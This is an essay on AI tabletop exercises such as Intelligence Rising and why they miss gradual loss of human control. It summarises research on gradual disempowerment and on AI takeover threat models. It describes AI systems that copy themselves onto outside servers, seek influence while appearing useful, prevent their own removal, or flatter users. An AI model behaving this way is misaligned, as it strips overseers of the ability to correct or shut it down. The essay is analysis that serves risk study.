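# AI futures that tabletop exercises struggle to represent

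## What tabletop exercises are and what gradual loss of control means

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or game in which people take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. The method grew out of military wargaming. Since the late 2010s, universities and think tanks have used it to rehearse the arrival of very capable AI, with participants playing presidents, ministers and company heads. Organisers often call these AI exercises wargames too.

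A tabletop exercise might cover a few weeks. An AI system at a leading laboratory copies itself onto outside servers, the players argue about whether to shut down data centres, and play stops when they have regained control of the system or failed to. Gradual loss of control could instead take ten years. A supermarket chain lets software set its prices, then pick its suppliers, then decide which branches close. Over the same decade, a benefits office lets a model draft its rulings, and the staff eventually stop reading the drafts. Without any open conflict, people may end the decade in the same positions they held at the start but with much less say over what their organisations do.

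Tabletop exercises mostly show an abrupt loss of control, in which humans lose the ability to direct or correct AI systems through an identifiable event or short crisis. Control might instead be lost gradually over a decade, as human influence over institutions shrinks through many small changes, none of which is decisive on its own. Researchers disagree about which is the greater danger.

### One turn of a game

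A tabletop exercise runs in turns, each covering a fixed span of scenario time. The facilitator runs the game and, in most AI games, also decides the results of the players' actions. At the start of each turn, the facilitator briefs the players on the state of the world, such as which company has the best model, how far behind its rivals are, and what the newspapers have found out. Some of this information may go to only one team. The teams then negotiate, often in private and with some bluffing. Finally, each team commits to a few actions, openly or in secret. For example, the American team might restrict chip exports while the Chinese team tries to steal a model.

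The facilitator then decides what those actions achieve, a step called adjudication, which may rely on judgement, written rules, dice or a computer model. Suppose the theft succeeds and the export ban leaks early. The facilitator updates the world, adjusts any tracks (numbers kept during the game for background conditions such as global stability) and briefs the players for the next turn. Organisers can also add an inject, which is new information or an outside event, such as a whistleblower's memo.

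*Intelligence Rising*, a game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, follows this pattern with four to twelve players. Each turn represents two years, and a session takes about four hours, often covering ten to fourteen years of scenario time. In the original free-form version, the scenario typically ran until "radically transformative" AI appeared, which the designers define as AI that could bring practically irreversible change to most important aspects of life.

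Other exercises cover a single crisis. In April 2025 Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang ran one in Washington, which they describe in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Participants heard a briefing on AI risks and then played the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, among others. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. While the participants worked on this, the organisers added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had reached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work).

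Players in such a game face a series of decision points, moments when an identifiable actor chooses between options with visibly different results. For example, they may have to decide whether to contain the system or keep watching it, or whether to tell the allies or wait. The supermarket chain's decade has few such moments, and none that would be brought to a president.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

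In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known argument that such a decade could end badly. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do today. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but they argue that the rest is that these systems cannot run without people. A firm needs workers, so it pays out part of its revenue as wages. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Ideas need living followers, so a culture that ruined its members would not last.

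Capable AI can remove that need. In the economy, AI takes over the work first and then many of the decisions, because a manager who checks every choice an AI makes is slower than a competitor who does not. A state that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. The authors compare such a state to rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and often answer less to their people. Replacing police and soldiers with machines would also remove people's power to refuse orders. Once machines produce most stories, arguments and even companionship, culture can survive without keeping people productive.

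In this account, nobody has to want the outcome. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the group's paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that decision-makers at every level will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. An executive who understands and dislikes the trend can still go along with it.

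These social problems become a loss of control because the systems are linked. Suppose workers lose their bargaining power. A government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying the money out to citizens. By then, though, the companies may supply much of the state's revenue and advise its legislators, and their products may shape what voters read about the tax. The companies would have both the means and a strong motive to oppose it. If they succeed, they grow, and the next attempt is harder. People normally use politics to fix a failing economy and public debate to fix failing politics, but in this scenario all three are weakening together.

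Much of the later dispute depends on how well the AI systems in the scenario behave. "Alignment" usually means that an AI system does what its developers or users want. The group maintain that their argument holds even if AI systems are aligned in roughly that sense, and that even giving every citizen a fully aligned AI representative would not necessarily be enough. An AI system can do what a ministry wants even if the ministry no longer serves anyone.

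*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment strictly. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. They might still be numerous and prosperous, and might keep their formal authority. The paper rates effective human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). A low value describes people's influence at one date, not whether they could recover it. Dependence does not inevitably lead to disempowerment either. For example, a city that relies on software to run its buses can still change supplier.

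### Christiano's whimper and bang

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a related decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), six years before Kulveit and Douglas. People who cite it for the slow story sometimes forget the second of its two parts.

The first part concerns measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that are quick to measure. A police force can find out within months what lowers the number of reported crimes. The force will find it much harder to learn whether it is preventing crime, and it can lower the reported number by discouraging people from reporting. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between progress on easily measured goals and progress on other goals, since it can search vast numbers of strategies for whatever moves the measured figure. Companies would then increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.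 When investors tried to use their wealth for some purpose, their advisers would falsely convince them that they were having an effect.

Christiano describes a gradual loss of control that he calls "going out with a whimper". For a while people notice flaws in the measures and fix them. Eventually the system grows too complicated for humans to reason about, so machines take over the job of correcting it too, and they pursue some measurable target of their own. Popular movements may push for reform, but most will be badly aimed. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile most people really are getting richer, so thoughtful observers can disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a date on which everyone agrees that control has been lost.

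The second part, the "bang", is abrupt. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to score well in training. They would make themselves useful for as long as that helped them gain influence. Engineers would fix small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized failure ever served as a warning. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could cause a few automated systems to go wrong. The disruption would push others outside the conditions they learned in, and the failures would spread until society could not recover. Christiano adds a bloodless variant in which military leaders issue an order and it is ignored.

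Christiano's "bang" depends on his "whimper", or at least on the delegation that goes with it, because a cascade of automation failures is fatal only to a society that has automated nearly everything. A game that opened on the day of the cascade could therefore accurately represent the end of his threat model (an account of who or what would cause a harm, and through which steps) and still omit the years when prevention was easiest. Christiano says that if AI progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the familiar story of a sudden takeover, because society would have had no time to deploy AI widely before the crisis.

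### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the two pictures the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions pile up and weaken society's resilience until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

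Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Fabricated media have made public argument almost impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 (a figure from the story, not a forecast). A society could survive any one of these troubles, but together they leave it so brittle that a modest shock brings it down. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases from individually trivial emissions. In her sketch of the path, conditions partly recover several times while the overall trend worsens.

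People often group Kasirzadeh's argument with Kulveit and Douglas's as "gradual", and both are arguments against focusing on a single dramatic event. But Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, and most of the harms along the way are plainly harms, such as attacks, lies and unemployment. Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and Douglas describe, can end without a collapse, after a long series of steps that each looked like an improvement to the person who took it. Someone who wanted to put Kasirzadeh's scenario into a game could keep the final crisis and add the history that led to it, whereas gradual disempowerment has no obvious final scene.

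### Four slow processes

A slow process is a change that builds up from many small actions over months or years. These accounts rely mainly on four such processes.

Economic delegation is the transfer of work and business decisions from people to AI systems, one task at a time. It can begin before AI replaces any workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, includes the conjecture that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous machines. Suppose the people in those teams defer to the assistant on questions that involve values, such as what a newspaper should cover or which tenant deserves the flat. Even with a person still in every job, the teams' output could drift away from what people working alone would have chosen, and still beat theirs in the market because it is cheaper or faster.

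Cultural drift is a slow change in what people value, believe and find normal, as AI systems produce and select more of what they read, watch and talk to. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins here, because people govern the economy and the state with values they form in their culture. The point about values is persuasive. The paper also treats it as established that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is thin support for so large a claim.

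Bureaucratic inertia, the tendency of organisations to keep their procedures and priorities after circumstances have changed, delays remedies. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account of government around 2049, describes officials who rush to whichever sector is visibly collapsing and neglect the gradual decline of people's role in the economy. In its scenario, elections still take place, and representatives approve what the algorithms recommend.

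But inertia delays harmful changes as well. If a hospital takes four years to approve a diagnostic system, doctors keep making the diagnoses for those four years. A rule that requires a human signature slows delegation for as long as the rule stands and the signatory actually reads the file. Once the hospital has switched, the same inertia helps keep the new system in place, which institutional economists call lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of railway gauges: Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" by law in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. So whether inertia protects human control depends a good deal on whether it sets in before or after the work is handed to AI.

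Public opinion, the last of the four, is what people think about AI and what they will accept, demand or vote for. It overlaps with cultural drift, but it is easier to measure with polls, and a scandal can change it in a week. The long-term trend moves more slowly, for instance as a population gets used to automated decisions or grows tired of them. Jedlička expects some groups to organise against AI because they have lost work to it, and others to defend it because their income depends on it.

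### Objections and replies

The most thorough critic of the gradual account is the researcher Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) challenges almost every step of it, though he calls the notes very rough. He first argues that if AI does all the work, people lose their wages, but the income goes to the owners of capital, who are still human. AI systems could invest on their behalf. Even if the systems earned wages, the low cost of copying them might drive those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson thinks this could lead to extreme inequality among humans, but he doesn't see how it would disempower all of them.

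Kulveit and Douglas's side replies that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and someone who lives entirely on assets has no wages to fall back on if those assets are stolen. Income in a person's name also doesn't necessarily give that person any power. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, who has no real say in how anyone spends it. These replies show how most people could lose their share, but they do less to explain why the owners as a group would lose out to machines, and Davidson has the stronger argument on that point.

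Davidson makes a similar argument about culture: AI may dominate the supply, but people with money control the demand. Davidson also expects people harmed by bad content to do visibly worse than those who avoid it, so others will copy those who flourish. The counterargument is that economists tend to take consumers' preferences as given, but those preferences come from culture, so whoever makes nearly all of the culture influences what people want to buy.

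If developers have solved alignment, leaders will also have truthful, extremely capable AI advisers who will warn them that they are about to lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps a few dozen people would have to agree on a remedy. Davidson likens their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by betraying the other, but players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation because each can punish a betrayal later. It is therefore unclear why these few people, fully informed, would compete until they had lost everything.

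The paper's defenders doubt that those people are in charge to begin with. Chief executives and presidents often serve their institutions more than they are served by them, and an institution's AI systems will probably answer to the institution. There is also no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. Some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems then take over.

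The European monarch who kept the title but lost the power is a weaker precedent for gradual loss of control than it seems, though it is the favourite of the idea's defenders. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II lost his throne. British monarchs quietly gave up their remaining power only later. This history of violent shocks followed by peaceful concessions resembles an abrupt loss of control at least as much as a gradual one.

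Davidson's own attempt at the strongest version of the gradual account may be more convincing than these replies. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models for particular customers. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant losses. New ideologies emerge to justify handing more over to AI. Truthful assistants remain on sale, but the people who want them tend to deploy less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Warnings are available, but few people want to hear them. Davidson found the story more plausible than he had expected, but he still guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

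Davidson also asks whether people could deal with the trouble as it appears. A coup or a takeover may leave no time to respond, whereas a slow decline gives people years to study it, with AI to help. Christiano had described an obstacle to turning back in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once society has handed its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, it has built a collective far more powerful than humanity. Society would have no other workforce to fall back on, and the existing one could prevent its own removal. This reply assumes that the AI workers would not want the change undone. If they would step aside when asked, the remaining problem is doing without their work, which is serious but less so. Davidson and Christiano could both be right about different years, and the outcome would then depend on whether people recognise the trouble while they can still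 reverse it.

Davidson also doubts that the situation in which gradual disempowerment is most distinctive would last. In that situation, AI systems are misaligned enough to let people down but not enough to seize power. Millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment throughout. They would either make progress, and the problem would fade, or sabotage the work, and the threat would be a takeover. He acknowledges one gap in this argument, which is that developers might learn how to build truthful systems that serve human interests and decide not to sell them.

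Some critics question whether the outcome would be bad. In a comment under Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that hardly anyone regrets it. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful decline in human power might be good from an ethical standpoint that favours no particular group. Davidson makes a more limited point, that if AI systems became wiser and better motivated than people, refusing to hand decisions to them could be a grave mistake. Neither argument is about how likely the decline is. The comparison with the aristocracy is also imperfect, because aristocrats' heirs became citizens with votes and nothing guarantees humans an equivalent place.

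Jedlička objects instead that the people in these stories hardly do anything. He reads Kasirzadeh and the Kulveit group as including only feedback that makes matters worse and omitting feedback that would slow the decline, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. The objection would not apply to Christiano, who allows that there may be large populist pushes for reform and that some countries may slow down, but expects the reformers to be mostly misdirected and those countries to fall behind. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so his examples are good evidence that people resist but weaker evidence that resistance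 changes the outcome.

They do change what the slow story would look like to the people living through it. In Jedlička's view, the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives, and events would unfold differently in the European Union, the United States and China because their institutions differ. There would then be strikes, elections and possibly riots during the decade of small delegations.

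## How turns, roles and referees leave out slow change

A designer could easily put those strikes, elections and riots into a tabletop exercise, because they give the players something to respond to. The small delegations of work to AI are harder to include. No player would spend an action on a benefits office that lets a model draft its rulings, and the facilitator would probably never mention it.

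Tabletop exercises leave out slow change partly because of the kind of problem people choose them for, and partly because of how a session runs. Five features of a session filter out slow change: the amount of scenario time each turn covers, the small number of actions, the choice of roles, referees' use of events to narrate outcomes, and the need to finish within hours. Designers could fix much of this, though probably not all of it.

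### Problems made of decisions

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early versions of *Intelligence Rising* and lists five conditions that make a problem suitable for role-play. Three come from a 1996 chapter by Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors, their options are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two, that people expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict, come from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.

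Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reports tests on real disputes, most of them already settled and disguised to prevent recognition. In a typical session, two pairs of people read their roles, prepared for twenty minutes and then negotiated across a table, for instance as an appliance maker and a supermarket chain discussing a joint discount scheme. Other people only read about the dispute and predicted the result. Averaged over five cases, the role-players reached the real decision 56% of the time, while the predictions were right 16% of the time, no better than chance.

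The advantage seems to come from the interaction between the parties. In two of the disputes, Armstrong gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the case from the decision-makers' point of view, without meeting an opponent. Their predictions were almost the same as those of people who knew nothing about the roles. The advantage also disappeared in a case with many sides. Washington and Lee University has run mock party conventions since 1908. In the twelve contests for which opinion polls also existed, the mock conventions and the polls each picked the right presidential candidate eight times. Five disputes and one series of conventions are limited evidence, and Armstrong admits that researchers may choose past cases because the outcome was surprising, which would make role-playing look more accurate than it is.

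Gradual loss of control fits these conditions badly. Many organisations take part and respond to one another, but a supermarket chain that lets software choose its suppliers isn't in conflict with anyone in particular, and the immediate change is small. Armstrong recommends asking experts about small changes, and Avin and colleagues say that forecasters can extrapolate from current or historical examples. Neither suggestion quite covers small monthly changes that add up to an enormous one over ten years.

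Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, argues that an analyst can project other actors' behaviour without thinking about strategy if those actors are numerous and deal with each other through ordinary markets. This doesn't work when they are few and large and make distinct choices, as the oil exporters of OPEC would if the United States introduced a carbon tax. A game helps in the OPEC case, but economic delegation looks much more like the market case.

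The usual definition of a war game also favors decisions over slow change. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) borrows it from Peter Perla, a leading writer on the subject, who defines a war game as a model or simulation, without real forces, in which opposing players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions in turn. Under this definition, a process that continues regardless of what the players decide can only be background. Choosing a role-playing game to study AI therefore focuses the study on decisions, which is sensible if the question is how Washington might respond to a stolen AI model.

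### How much time a turn covers

Take an invented country in which AI systems make 10% of the decisions that firms and public offices once left to their staff, such as which supplier to use, which claim to pay and whom to interview. The share grows logistically, which means slowly at first, fastest around the halfway mark, and slowly again as it approaches 100%. With a growth rate of 0.6 a year, the share after *t* years is

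$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-0.6t}}$$

where 9 is the starting ratio of human decisions to AI decisions.

| Time since the start | Share of decisions made by AI |
|---|---|
| One week | 10.1% |
| Nine months | about 15% |
| Two years | 27% |
| Four years | 55% |
| Six years | 80% |
| Eight years | 93% |

In a crisis exercise with one-week turns, the share would rise from 10% to 10.5% over five turns, a change too small for any facilitator to brief the players on. Setting the crisis in a later year wouldn't help, because the share never rises by more than about 0.3 percentage points a week.

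With two-year turns, the change is large enough to see, but players see it as a series of jumps. They learn that the share of decisions made by AI systems has reached 27%, then 55%, then 80%, each time after it has happened. AI systems begin to make most of the decisions about three years and eight months in, between two briefings. A player who had seen the share rise from 10% to 27% and expected the same increase again would forecast 44% and think there was still a turn left to act. (People also misjudge accumulating quantities in experiments.) In a real country, a statistics office could publish the figure every month, and a minister who had ignored it in year two could still act in year three, whereas the player has to wait until year four.

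Nine-month turns would be a compromise, but a decade would need thirteen of them, and the games that Avin and colleagues describe typically ran for four to eight. Parson met the same difficulty with climate change, though designers of crisis games rarely do. When consequences take decades to appear, the steps between decisions have to be long, and he found it hard to keep what happens in between from seeming arbitrary.

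Public opinion is hard to represent at any turn length. One-week turns can show a scandal but are too short to show the long-term trend. Two-year turns are long enough for the trend, if the facilitator thinks to mention it, but a scandal may start and fade between briefings.

### How many things the players can do

Suppose a game has four teams, each taking two actions a turn, and covers a decade in five two-year turns. The players then have 40 actions for ten years of world history. *Intelligence Rising* uses the same two-action limit to make attention scarce, although its teams also assign research staff separately (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024).

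If the invented country has 10,000 organisations and each hands one task to an AI system every three months, they will make 400,000 such decisions over the decade, or 10,000 for every action in the game.

Players with so few actions tend to use them on things that seem important enough, such as an export ban, a treaty or a raid on a data centre. Presidents also have to ration their attention, so this is a fairly realistic picture of how they make decisions. But the resulting history of the decade consists almost entirely of large, deliberate acts.

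Giving players more actions per turn might not help much. Security Nexus' *Diagnosing Strategic Miscalculation with Epistemic Wargaming* (2026) contrasts highly visible actions, which attract attention but matter little, with obscure administrative ones, which bind institutions, become very hard to reverse once people treat them as normal, and tend to determine the outcome. The article attributes the focus on visible actions partly to professional training. Security officials are good at signalling, reassuring allies and managing crises, and they fall back on those skills even where structural change is slow and its consequences arrive late. If that is right, officials with ten actions a turn would mostly use the extra ones for signalling.

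Exercises also leave out changes that continue unless someone stops them, as delegation does in the invented country. Nothing changes in the exercise until someone acts, and if no team spends an action on automation, the facilitator has no particular reason to bring it up. Cultural drift is the extreme case. A government can fund a broadcaster or ban an app, but no team can choose "people gradually come to prefer talking to machines" as its move.

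### Who gets a seat

The more structured game that Avin and colleagues built in 2019 had eight roles: the American president and secretary of defence, the Chinese president and defence minister, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and Tencent. The designers wanted people to face hard strategic decisions from a position of power. They acknowledge that this focus left out people on the margins and the more detached viewpoints "that highlight systemic and emergent drivers", a phrase that fairly describes the slow processes.

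The designers had tried other roles in the early free-form games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that actors who neither did advanced AI research nor had the authority to govern it had few actions available and tended not to affect the outcome much. The designers suggest that adding such actors might make only a marginal difference in reality, too.

That inference is shaky. The game's story leads up to radically transformative AI, so players have influence only to the extent that they can build it, steal it or stop it. A trade union or a television network will have little influence by that standard. Besides, even in the gradual account, each purchasing manager alone is negligible. That account is about the combined effect of a million of them, which a designer can't test by adding a single purchasing manager to the game.

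The choice of roles is the main reason tabletop exercises leave out bureaucratic inertia. When one or two people play the United States government, the person who gives the order also, in effect, carries it out. In a real government, the president, the agency head, the procurement lawyer and the clerk who signs the file are different people with different reasons for delay. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson 1996) describes a game that Parson ran the year before, which left out how countries would carry out their climate policies at home. To include this, he would have needed many roles below the national level, and he doubted that anyone could do so in such an exercise.

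### What the facilitator narrates

In one early game in Cambridge, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended with a description of the world in 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, but people were mostly content because of universal basic income and other social services. The *New York Times* had confirmed from several sources that artificial general intelligence existed, and China was preparing to build a small city on Mars.

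Mass unemployment with a contented public would be unusual in modern politics, and much of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is about whether it could last. In this game, it took two sentences to describe. In deciding what the players' actions had caused, the facilitator also decided, knowingly or not, that a welfare state could replace wages without much trouble. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the free-form games relied heavily on the facilitator's "world model" and say they tried to improve it by keeping up with the research. Still, Davidson and Kulveit could each facilitate that game with the same players taking the same actions, and describe two quite different publics in 2035.

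Referees also normally start from something a team did, which makes the story clear because someone is responsible for each event. This works poorly for gradual changes that no single actor is responsible for, such as lenders letting software decide a few more applications this year than last. Such changes are also not newsworthy, so a facilitator with ten minutes for a briefing will talk about an event like a blockade instead.

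Orders also take effect faster in an exercise than they would in a real government. Suppose that in the second turn the American team orders every federal agency to have a human official approve each decision about benefits. The facilitator checks that the president has the authority, perhaps rolls a die, and announces at the next briefing that the rule is in force. This leaves out the eighteen months spent drafting the rule, the fight over it in court, and the officials who approve four hundred files a day without opening them.

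Games without inertia can make the slow danger look either worse or milder than it is. It can look worse because real institutions are slow to adopt AI, and milder because an order to reverse course takes effect at once, like any other order. A team that first notices the trend when AI makes 80% of the decisions can order the work returned to people and see this happen by the next turn, even though the staff who used to do it left years ago. Such games leave out lock-in, which is most of what makes a gradual loss of control hard to undo.

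### Finishing in an afternoon

A session has to end, and players like to know how it turned out. A crisis has a natural ending. In a scenario about slow change, the facilitator can always add another two years, and the last briefing will look much like the one before it.

One workaround is to speed up the timeline. Avin and colleagues accelerated technological progress so that dramatic changes would arrive while politics was still recognisable. They did this partly because they doubted that anyone could realistically play the politics of 2050 or 2100, and because role-play works best with large, uncertain effects. A faster timeline also made the setting more engaging and dramatic. They also thought decision-makers most needed the preparation if transformation might come within decades. They warn players about the fast timeline in every debrief.

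Parson describes another way out, which he calls a *deus ex machina*. In games that cover decades, designers and players are both tempted to introduce a huge technological breakthrough, or a political or religious movement, that solves the problem or makes it unimportant. In an AI game, the arrival of a superhuman system can do the same. Once it appears, what the players did or didn't do about jobs, schools or public broadcasting no longer matters much.

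Knowing which turn is the last also affects how players treat each other. Davidson's case for cooperation among AI leaders depended on their expecting to meet again, and the players' characters won't meet after the final turn. Some players will still keep their promises, because they take the role seriously or will see the other team socially afterwards, but they no longer have the main reason Davidson gave.

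Parson's climate exercise is the best evidence on how this format handles a slow problem. He ran it over three days in July 1995 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria. Twenty-five people, including government officials, academics and people from industry, formed four teams representing the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. They spent one day on a climate conference set in 2005 and one day on a conference set in 2020. Parson gave each team a computer model, partly to draw their attention to consequences many decades away.

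The teams hardly used the climate model on the first day. On the second, two teams ran it to show that another country was the main source of the problem. Only the Chinese team seriously tried to find out how much climate change would hurt them, and they didn't believe the model's answer, which was a single damage figure for each region. The teams spent most of their effort bargaining. China had opened by inviting $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of foreign investment over twenty years, and in the final minutes the teams hurriedly agreed on a $9 billion fund for a three-year pilot.

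Parson had also tried to make the long run feel urgent. In the 2020 scenario, Europeans were panicking over a new Little Ice Age, but the European team decided they were rich enough to adapt and declined to treat it as a crisis. Parson thought they might be right. Perhaps climate change, however grave over many decades, can never be a crisis at any one moment, in which case inventing a crisis won't persuade players of its gravity.

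This game ended without a catastrophe. The players turned a slow problem into a negotiation and closed it with a deal, because they could finish a deal in the time available. So the format may push players towards anything they can settle by the end of the day, rather than towards disaster in particular. In AI games, where the scenario usually includes a race and a dangerous machine, that outcome is more likely to be a takeover or a treaty. However, this was only one run, and Parson blamed much of the trouble on his own design. He had asked for too many kinds of task at once, given people too little time to prepare, and had no control team to push the discussion along. He continued to recommend games for global environmental problems, which are very slow.

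### What better design could fix

A game can divide time into steps and still represent slow change. Economists use time steps constantly, and the climate model in Parson's exercise took inputs in fifteen-year steps, far longer than any turn in an AI game. In the invented country, the ratio of AI decisions to human ones starts at 1 to 9. If a facilitator multiplies that ratio by 3.32 at every two-year turn, which takes a few seconds on a phone, AI's share of decisions comes out at 27%, 55%, 80% and 93%, exactly as on the smooth curve.

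A model updates every quantity at every step, whether or not anyone has acted. *Climate Action Gaming Experiment* (Singer and Matchett, 2015) describes a game built this way. Players representing six world regions made policy decisions every five years, and each region's economy bore the costs of climate change and of the policies. The game started from a future that extended historical trends, which continued if players did nothing and changed in response to their decisions.

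A facilitator could do the same with a track for delegation, reading out the figure at each briefing along with the values for the months in between. They could also let an order take effect two turns late or at half strength. *Intelligence Rising* already has some mechanisms of this kind, including a stability track that tends to fall, American elections every second turn, and extra checks before the United States can nationalise a company. Designers therefore make orders instant and keep the world unchanged by default mostly out of habit.

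The preference for crises is also a design choice. The Atlantic Council (2020), a think tank in Washington, wanted to study how great powers modernise their armed forces over many years. Its designers found such long competitions harder to model than operations with a fixed time and place, so they built games about the investments each side makes before any crisis or battle. Designers of AI exercises could make a similar choice, but some have reasons not to. Avin and colleagues count surprising edge cases among the chief virtues of role-play, and they value conflict because it helps to produce them. A game about a decade in which every step was predictable would not serve that purpose.

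Roles may suit one part of slow change better than the critics think. In another of Armstrong's studies, groups played the board of the drug company Upjohn, which had just heard that government scientists wanted its drug Panalba off the market. They had 45 minutes and no opponent. Of 83 groups in twelve countries, none withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as the real company did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% said they would keep selling it.

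Kulveit and Douglas's account depends on people like these, who do things in their official role that they would reject in private. A designer could have players act as the supermarket chain's board, tell them that a competitor has stopped checking its software's decisions, and see what they do. The Panalba boards faced a single stark choice, though, so the study shows the pressure of a role but not how a thousand such choices add up.

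Some limits would survive any redesign. A dozen people can't play a million, and they can consider only so many moves in four hours. The hardest limit to get round is that once the designer has put the trend into the game, someone must decide how much the players can change it. Suppose that in year four of the invented country, with AI making 55% of the decisions, the players pass a law that requires human approval. If the designer assumes that the law halves the growth rate, AI makes 80% of the decisions by year eight. If the law is instead assumed to turn growth into an equally fast decline, the share is back at 10% by then. Kulveit and Douglas would expect competition to weaken such a law, while Davidson has more faith in well-advised leaders. The players pass the same law in both games, so the designer has settled that disagreement in advance by choosing the law's effect.

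## Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The designers of *Intelligence Rising* also had to settle questions like these, such as how much harm an unregulated product does and how unemployment affects an election. They have also published the largest record of any single AI strategy game. The account, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. It came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

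The record consists mostly of what three facilitators remember. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together, and all three helped design the game. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each session, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, gave each of the three a summary of their own forms. They then each wrote answers to three questions and sorted the answers into groups together.

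As a result, the paper mostly reports frequencies as "most games" or "quite a few games". Its examples of themes on the form are agreements, military action or threats, espionage and competition for researchers, all of which somebody has to decide on. A facilitator using the form as a reminder would probably recall a blockade more easily than a gradual change in how offices worked.

### From free play to a structured game

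The game began with a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017, which CSER says "did not end well". Over the next two years, Avin and others ran free-form games in which players chose their own roles and could try anything. Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that came up at least once. About half are social or economic, including unemployment, inequality and unrest, redistribution of wealth, religion, new social movements, entertainment and social robots. A single game often covered five or more topics from the list.

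At a five-day workshop in 2019, the designers turned this into the structured game, with two government teams and two company teams. Each team commits to two policy actions without knowing the others' choices, and assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances are prerequisites for others. Four numbers measure each team's hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to determine whether an action works, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success.

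The 43 games used a simplified tree with two branches. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree holds the two technologies that the designers consider radically transformative: an artificial general intelligence that pursues goals, and "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that can together do the same work.

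The facilitators sorted the recurring trends in these games into twelve groups, which concern espionage, races, rival blocs, Taiwan, cooperation, slow governments, American elections, autonomous weapons, talent hoarding and chip supply. None is about religion, entertainment or what happens to people who lose their jobs. This list isn't strictly comparable to the one from the free-form games, which includes anything that came up even once. But players in the free-form games evidently could explore social change, while every team in the structured game has more useful things to do with its two actions.

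### How the rules represent slow change

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce the game to players, describes two ways everyone can lose. A team can develop a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures, or a track called global stability can reach 0. The first is an abrupt loss of control, and the second is the closest the rules come to a gradual one.

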